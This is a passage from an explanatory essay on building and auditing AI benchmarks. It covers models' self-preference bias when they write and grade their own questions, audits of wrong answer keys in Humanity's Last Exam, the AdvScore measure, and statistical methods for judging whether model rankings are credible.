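Gould and colleagues also used the game to test whether weak models can rank strong ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 played first, and their questions were then given to two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 ranked above Sonnet 3.5 on these questions, and the order barely changed when the stronger models joined the game and wrote their own.

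This is possible because the setter doesn't need to know the answer. A weak model can write a program whose output it can't predict, and running the program gives the correct answer. Weak setters in a game like MathDuels have to work out their own answers, so the finding may not apply there. The test was also fairly easy, since it involved a single pair of models and Sonnet 4 was well ahead of every other model in the full game. The finding also applies only to models without tools, because a solver that can run code gets every question right.

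The setter's instructions promise one point for a valid question and one point for each question that the setter itself answers correctly, including its own. They never directly pay for an opponent's error. Elsewhere the instructions explain that the way to win is to write questions that competitors can't answer, so the setter still has a reason to make them hard. But a setter that can't answer its own question loses a point, which makes traps less attractive than under a rule that pays for every failure. (The points exist only in the instructions. The TrueSkill ranking depends on how well the models answer, and question writing doesn't count.)

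Because the ranking includes a model's answers to its own questions, a setter that favours its own strengths can raise its position. Gould and colleagues found little sign of this in the full set. They then kept only the questions that the setter itself answered correctly more than 55% of the time. On these, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each beat the average by more on their own questions than on anyone else's, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close. (The text adds Haiku 3.5 to the list, but according to the chart's caption Haiku 3.5 had no questions left.)

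That filter would create a preference even if the setters had none. Suppose A and B each answer half of A's 100 questions correctly, independently of each other. If Gould and colleagues keep only the 50 that A got right, A scores 100% and B still scores about 50%. This is the reverse of the failure filter's bias, described in the previous section. Any benchmark that makes setters solve their own questions, as ZeroSumEval does, risks this bias if its builders count those answers in the setter's score.

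### Why models do better on their own tests

Comparing model-written tests with human-written ones gives better evidence. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a panel of models, so an average model scores 1. This relative score was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher for language understanding. A model that is average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on the one it wrote.

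To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

| What the tested model supplied | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys contribute most to a model's advantage on its own questions, because the model often repeats the mistakes in its keys and gets credit for them. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to the keys. These percentages are shares of the sum of three effects, which exceeds the total advantage, so they indicate an order of importance and not an exact division. Yuan and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of the human annotators in some of the comparisons.

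Pooling questions from several setters removed most of the bias. In one set of mathematics experiments, the bias began at 0.121. Mixing the setters' topics, having them reword each other's questions and letting them correct their answer keys after seeing other models' answers reduced it only to 0.100. Combining the setters' tests into one then lowered it to 0.022, and giving less weight to tests that disagreed with the rest lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with the human-written test rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

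Much of this is dilution. If five setters contribute equally, each writes a fifth of the questions, so an advantage of 0.100 on its own questions becomes about 0.020 overall. Tournaments like MathDuels and LivingArena go further by never scoring a model on its own questions, which removes the main way a wrong answer key can help the model that wrote it.

Closely related models can still benefit from answering each other's questions. MathDuels, for example, enters GPT-5.4 at both high and low effort, and the two versions answer each other's problems and probably make some of the same mistakes. In LivingArena's 18-model tournament, Chen and colleagues removed each company's models in turn and found that this hardly changed the order of the others (rank correlations of at least 0.99). This doesn't test whether a company's models help each other. To check that, Chen and colleagues would have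 to keep those models in the tournament and leave out only the questions the models wrote for one another.

A model that writes the questions gains a further advantage if it also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in less widely used languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and grade the translations. Each of the three models ranked itself first. When an independent program did the grading, the models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts. When the models also did the grading, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

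This task has no answer keys, so wrong keys can't be causing the bias. Short phrases recurred over and over in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, and Gemini translated such texts better than its competitors did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, though not equally for every model. The advantage was smaller in languages that the models write well, so English questions may be less affected.

### What to report

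A single rating can obscure why a model ranks where it does. In The Token Games, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a rating of 1000 and GPT-5.5 at low effort has 739, although GPT-5.5 solved more puzzles and won more rounds as a setter. It solved 89.3% of valid puzzles, the fifth-best result of 18, and won 9.5% of its rounds as a setter, compared with 69.5% and 1.8% for Haiku. GPT-5.5 probably rates lower because it lost many points by writing puzzles for which its own input failed, while Haiku wrote easy puzzles that worked. The rating would therefore mislead someone choosing a model to solve problems.

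It is better to publish each model's solver score, hit rate, rejection rate and reasoning setting. The solver score should account for the difficulty of the questions the model received.

Each figure also needs an interval. Resampling the questions, as Xu and colleagues do, shows how much the results depend on which questions the setters wrote. It can also show how often a ranking holds more directly than a range of ratings can. Henniger and Poesia report that the same two models came first and second, in the same order, in 97% of their resamples, but the same three models made up the top three in only 61%.

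If benchmark builders combine the scores for writing and solving questions, they should show how the ranking changes with the weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads MathDuels when the two count equally, but GPT-5.4 would lead if writing counted for less than about 26% of the total.

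## Auditing a finished benchmark

Someone deciding whether to trust a benchmark usually can't rerun the process that made it, but can have a sample of its questions checked. Humanity's Last Exam is the best-documented example. People wrote its questions, so it also shows that rewarding questions that models get wrong causes problems even when no model writes them.

*Humanity's Last Exam* describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models. Every model had to get a free-form question wrong, and at most one could get a multiple-choice question right. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went to expert reviewers, who were told they could skip fully checking a worked solution if it would take over five minutes. A question with a wrong answer key could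 therefore pass the model test easily and had a fair chance of passing review. After the release, the organisers offered a bounty for reports of errors, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

### Three audits of one exam

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the chemistry and biology questions of Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on them. In July 2025 it published an audit in which human reviewers and AI tools compared the answer keys with published research. They found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

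The organisers replied in a later version of their paper. They had already run two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading American universities solved the questions in full. Organisers, auditors and the question's author then discussed each disputed answer until they agreed. The organisers used the first audit to find and fix common kinds of flaw, and in the second they measured a 15.4% rate of expert disagreement. If that figure is based on about 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 21%.

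In a further review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, 18% were judged to be disputed. Counting every question on which even one expert dissented would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The organisers argue that a single reviewer is unreliable on such questions, because sometimes only one of several reviewers knew the decades-old paper that confirmed the answer key. They also say that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm.

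Both ways of counting can bias the estimate. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each notices a real flaw 60% of the time. At least one of them will notice 94% of flaws, but a majority will notice only 65%. Counting a question as flawed when any reviewer objects therefore catches more flaws, but it also mislabels more sound questions. The 25% from that method may be too high, and the 18% from majority vote may be too low.

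A third audit covered the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts judge each question, its key and its worked solution. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. (The researchers work at Alibaba, and its Qwen models are among those they tested.)

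That 73% of the exam includes many questions whose repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues don't state how many of the text-only questions needed a new key or wording, but their results imply about 26%. The repairs raised GPT-5.2's score by 38.04 percentage points on those questions and by 9.95 on the full text-only exam, and 9.95 is about 26% of 38.04. The results for four of the other six models imply the same share, and those for the remaining two imply 24% and 29%.

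| Audit | Subjects | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' second audit | All | Disagreement that remained after discussion | 15.4% |
| Organisers' later review | Biology, chemistry, health | Disagreement among several experts | 18% |
| The same review | Biology, chemistry, health | One dissenting expert | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | Conflict with published research | About 29% |
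| Zhai and colleagues | All, text only | Experts changed the question or key | About 26% |

Anyone using the original exam should probably assume that between a seventh and a quarter of its questions have a serious problem, and perhaps more in biology and chemistry. The 689 unresolved questions could also raise the share.

The repaired questions were fairly easy compared with the rest of the exam. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right but, by the same arithmetic, only 24% of the others. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the repaired questions right and about 40% of the others. A failure filter should produce this pattern, because it admits an easy question if the answer key is wrong. But models also proposed some of the repairs, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final choice, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

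When repairing a benchmark question, it can be hard to decide which answer is right. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question asked what share the larger model should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has run this check could still defend the original answer. The question should have stated whether it meant the theory or a real machine, and changing the key doesn't fix that.

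### Human writers and AdvScore

The trivia writers in the first section, some of whom resorted to vagueness, were under similar pressure. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber gave them live feedback on whether a question had fooled the models. The writers submitted 399 questions, fewer than half of which reached the competition. No machine could answer 163 of those, and no human team could answer 73 of the 163 either. One of the weaker questions asked for "the piece of clothing worn underneath the shirt", which could be an undershirt or, in some places, pants.

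To reward better questions, the researchers scored writers partly on the absolute difference between a question's difficulty for people and for machines, so a question that was easy for machines and hard for people also scored well. A later measure, AdvScore, corrects this. It is designed to measure whether skilled people can answer a question that skilled models can't, and whether the question separates stronger from weaker answerers (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024, *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*).

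AdvScore uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that includes Rasch's formula from the previous section. It adds a second number for each question, its discrimination $\gamma$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(s-d)}}.$$

As before, $s$ is the answerer's ability and $d$ is the question's difficulty. When $\gamma$ is large, the chance of success rises steeply as ability passes the difficulty. When $\gamma$ is zero, every answerer has the same 50% chance.

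The second number helps identify bad questions that the success rate alone would miss. The researchers compare "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, with "Who founded Tbilisi?" The same number of people might get each one right, but better-informed people should do better on the second question, while success on the first depends mostly on which Georgia they think of.

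The score for each question is

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}(1+\kappa).$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance that a typical skilled person succeeds minus the chance that a typical skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The term $\delta$ penalizes disagreement among the best people. The bonus $\kappa = 1 - e^{-\gamma}$ rewards discrimination.

Suppose skilled people have an ability of 1, skilled models have an ability of 0, and the question has a difficulty of 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 2, people succeed 73% of the time and models 27%, so $\mu$ is 0.46. With a small penalty of $\delta = 0.05$, the score is 0.82. If $\gamma$ is only 0.2, the success rates are 52% and 48%, and the score falls to about 0.06.

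Human answers are essential because a model's failure looks the same whether the question is hard or broken. If skilled people succeed, the question at least has an answer that they can find. The disagreement penalty adds less protection than a reader might expect from its name, because for crowd workers it measures the spread in their *predicted* chances of success, not whether they gave different answers. When $\gamma$ is zero, every prediction is 50% and the penalty disappears, so a very ambiguous question scores low only because $\mu$ is also zero.

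Like PAIRED's reward, AdvScore can favour an ambiguous question, such as the one about the tank that "loses 1% a minute". This can happen if people and models tend to read the question differently and the answer key matches the people's reading.

Sung, Gor and colleagues compared four datasets using answers from people and ten models:

| Dataset | Human advantage ($\mu$) | Discrimination bonus ($\kappa$) | AdvScore |
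|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

A negative score means the skilled models did better than the skilled people. Bamboogle's questions separate strong answerers from weak ones as well as AdvQA's do, but they no longer favour people. The bonus for high discrimination makes Bamboogle's score worse because it multiplies a negative number. TrickMe had the highest score against the models of 2020 and then declined sharply, while Bamboogle and FM2 have been negative since 2022.

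AdvQA ranked first and declined least, but its creators used AdvScore to reward its writers, so a high score was the goal. It is also the newest set, and questions too hard for recent models should usually be too hard for older ones, which would make its decline look small.

### When questions are too hard for most people

AdvScore works well for trivia because many people can attempt every question, but it works poorly for research mathematics. If almost nobody outside a narrow field can answer a question, the human success rate is close to zero, so $\mu$ can't be much above zero, however good the question is. Using only specialists helps, but perhaps only three people in the world are suitable for a given question, and they may not be suitable for the next. That is too little data to estimate anyone's ability or any question's discrimination.

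A negative score isn't necessarily a fault either. If models are better than people at a task, a test that measures the difference between two models can be useful even if every person would fail it.

For such questions, a builder has to replace "people can answer it" with a weaker standard. Specialists can solve a sample with unlimited time, tools and access to the literature, or they can just verify the answer key and its argument and confirm that no other answer fits. Verification takes less work but is less independent, because a reader who already knows the answer may miss a mistake in a persuasive argument. A paper should state which standard it used, because "checked by experts" could describe either.

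### How to run an audit

The most useful audit estimates how many questions are flawed and where the flaws are. A suitable procedure is:

1. Run several solvers that had no part in making the benchmark. Divide the questions into those that all of them got right according to the key, those that some got right and those that none did.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, and mix the samples so that the experts don't know which group a question came from.
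3. Give each question to at least two qualified experts who didn't write it. Have them solve it independently before they see the key or any model's answer.
4. Show them the key and its explanation. Record whether they change their minds and why, and ask a third expert to settle disputes.
5. Classify each problem as a wrong key, an ambiguity, missing information, a false premise or contradiction, or an irrelevant obstacle. Keep "unresolved" as a separate category.
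6. Report the share of flawed questions in each group and overall, with intervals.

Questions that no model solved need the highest sampling rate, because flawed questions tend to end up among them. Questions that every model solved still need some checking, because the models can make the same mistake as the answer key.

The expert solves each question before seeing the answer key because a plausible key might lead them to repeat the setter's mistake. NanoFlux's judge can make this error when it recalculates the setter's steps.

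Classifying a benchmark's faults shows what to repair. Of the questions in mathematics and in biology and medicine that Zhai and colleagues did not approve at first, more than 92% had valid wording but about 37% had wrong answer keys. A builder who finds this pattern needs better solutions. In computer science, 95% of the wording faults in repaired questions were in notation or terminology, which an editor can fix.

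If auditors find 12 flawed questions in a random sample of 100, the best estimate is 12%, but the true share could easily be quite different. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives

$$\frac{\hat d + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat d$ is the observed share, $n$ is the sample size and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 in 100, the interval is roughly 7% to 20%. Even if the auditors find no flaws in 50 questions, the interval extends to 7%. If another eight of the 100 questions remain unresolved, they should also report that the observed share could be as high as 20%, before allowing for sampling error.

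When the samples come from separate groups, the auditors have to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions:

| Solvers that matched the key | Questions | Checked | Flawed | Estimated flawed in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Some | 500 | 100 | 6 | 30 |
| None | 200 | 100 | 30 | 60 |

The estimate is 96 flawed questions, or 9.6%, with an interval of about 6% to 13%. Dividing the 37 flawed questions by the 250 checked would give 14.8%, which is too high because the auditors deliberately checked more of the worst group. The table shows that nearly a third of the questions that nobody solved are broken, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure progress with them.

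Models can help choose which questions to recheck. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty wording, the models' average stated confidence in their answers rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, so low confidence is a weak sign of a problem. The researchers also treated failure by several strong solvers as a reason to recheck a question, but didn't accept agreement between solvers as proof that the answer key was correct.

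A model auditor can miss flaws that people find, as a small check in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's system, BenchMaker, has a model write a whole benchmark from a description of what it should test. The researchers read 80 of its questions and found six flawed (7.5%, with an interval of about 3% to 15%), three with wrong answer keys and three with confusing wording. A model judge flagged five of the 80, including only three of those six.

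### What wrong keys do to scores

If 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 90%. A model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the setter or saw the keys in its training text. Wrong keys therefore make it harder to distinguish the best models.

Wrong answer keys also make a test look harder than it is. When Yuan, Feng and colleagues added two steps for correcting BenchMaker's mathematics keys, the error rate on its hardest questions fell from 54.8% to 43.4%. They suggest that wrong keys had made the models look worse, in which case the keys would account for about a fifth of the apparent difficulty. They then had BenchMaker imitate questions on which its own repeated answers often differed from the key. This and a set of suggested strategies raised the error rate to 65.0%.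 But wrong keys probably caused some of that increase too, because the score for the correctness of the keys fell from 0.987 to 0.922, on a scale where a human-written benchmark scores 1.

To work out the effect on a ranking, let $K$ be the share of questions with bad keys, $\theta$ a model's accuracy on the sound questions and $p$ the rate at which it matches the bad keys. Its expected score is

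$$\pi = (1-K)\theta + Kp.$$

Suppose $K$, the share of questions with wrong answer keys, is 10%, and model A gets 96% of the other questions right while model B gets 92%. If neither matches any of the wrong keys, they score 86.4% and 82.8%, which is the correct order. If B makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the questions and matches half the wrong keys, its score rises to 87.8%, above A's 86.4%.

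Something like this seems to have happened on the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam. With the original wording and answer keys, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19.0% on them and GPT-5.2 scored 14.4%. After the repairs, Gemini scored 48.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 52.5%, moving from third to first among the seven models. The order on the full exam didn't change, because most questions were the same and the leading models were far enough apart, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

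Yuan, Feng and colleagues offer a formula for deciding whether a difference between two models is credible when some keys are wrong. If the models' observed scores are $a$ and $b$ on $N$ questions, they calculate

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}{N}}}.$$

The p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good. It equals $1 - \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For scores of 82% and 78% on 1,000 questions, $z$ is 2.24 and the p-value is about 0.013, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

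(In an earlier version, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, presented $1 - \Phi(z)$ as the probability that the ranking is right. In this example, that would give a convincing lead a 1.3% chance of being real.)

The share of bad keys, $K$, doesn't appear in the formula. Yuan, Feng and colleagues conclude that some wrong keys don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking. That is true for a given pair of observed scores, but only if both models match the bad keys at the same rate. The term $Kp$ then adds the same amount to both scores and cancels in their difference.

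The assumption can easily fail. Suppose 10% of the keys are bad, and A matches 40% of them while B matches none. Accuracy on the sound questions is then $(0.82 - 0.04)/0.9$ for A and $0.78/0.9$ for B, both 86.7%. The models are equally good and the whole four-point lead comes from bad keys, but the p-value is still 0.013. Adding more questions of the same kind would tend to lower the p-value without correcting the error.

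A safer version subtracts the possible bias from the lead before dividing:

$$z' = \frac{(a-b) - K(p_A - p_B)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}{N}}}.$$

If A matches bad keys 20 percentage points more often than B, the bias is two points, $z'$ falls to 1.12 and the p-value rises to 0.13. An audit can estimate $K$ and both matching rates. If one of the two models is from the setter's family, a large difference between their matching rates is a reasonable assumption, because models often repeat the mistakes in keys they wrote.

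Even when the assumption holds, bad keys make small differences harder to detect. With 20% bad keys, a true lead of five points appears as four, and the builder needs roughly 56% more questions to detect it with the same confidence.

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both models answer the same questions. It is better to compare the number of questions only A got right with the number only B got right. If those are 70 and 30, then $z = (70-30)/\sqrt{70+30} = 4$, which is much stronger evidence of a difference than 2.24. This comparison doesn't correct for bad answer keys either, so those still need checking first.

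### Signs of trouble in a paper

A reader who can't commission an audit can still learn a lot from how a paper describes its checks.

The most serious warning sign is that no expert audited the *final* questions. The judge's rejection rate can't replace such an audit, and an audit done before a failure filter can greatly underestimate the flaws that remain after it. The paper should report how many questions the experts checked, how the researchers chose those questions, who the experts were, and whether they solved the questions before seeing the answer keys.

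Another useful check is which companies made the setter and the judge. ArenaBencher used GPT-4o for both jobs. BenchMaker's default setter was GPT-4o mini, and Yuan, Feng and colleagues evaluated its keys with o3-mini, another OpenAI model. In their earlier version they used Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, and the scores for the mathematics keys were similar (0.930 and 0.922), although the question format differed. That is mildly reassuring, but checking the keys with an expert or a program that computes the answers would give better evidence.

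A third warning sign is that models stop failing when someone rewords the questions. If a model can't solve the tank question, changing "litres" to "gallons" throughout shouldn't help it much. When a clearer wording raises the solve rate from 20% to 70%, the original probably tested how models interpret an awkward sentence. The comparison has to use new attempts at both versions, because some of the original failures may have been bad luck. Some benchmarks deliberately test sensitivity to wording, and for those the change is a valid result as long as both versions have the same clear answer.

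Finally, the paper should report how well people did on the benchmark. For questions that need no special knowledge, a human score is easy to get and can reveal flaws that don't show up in model scores, as it did with HellaSwag's filtered video questions. For specialist questions, the paper should report specialists' scores, along with the time limit and tools they had. If even specialists can't answer the questions, the paper should explain how anyone knows that the answer key is right.
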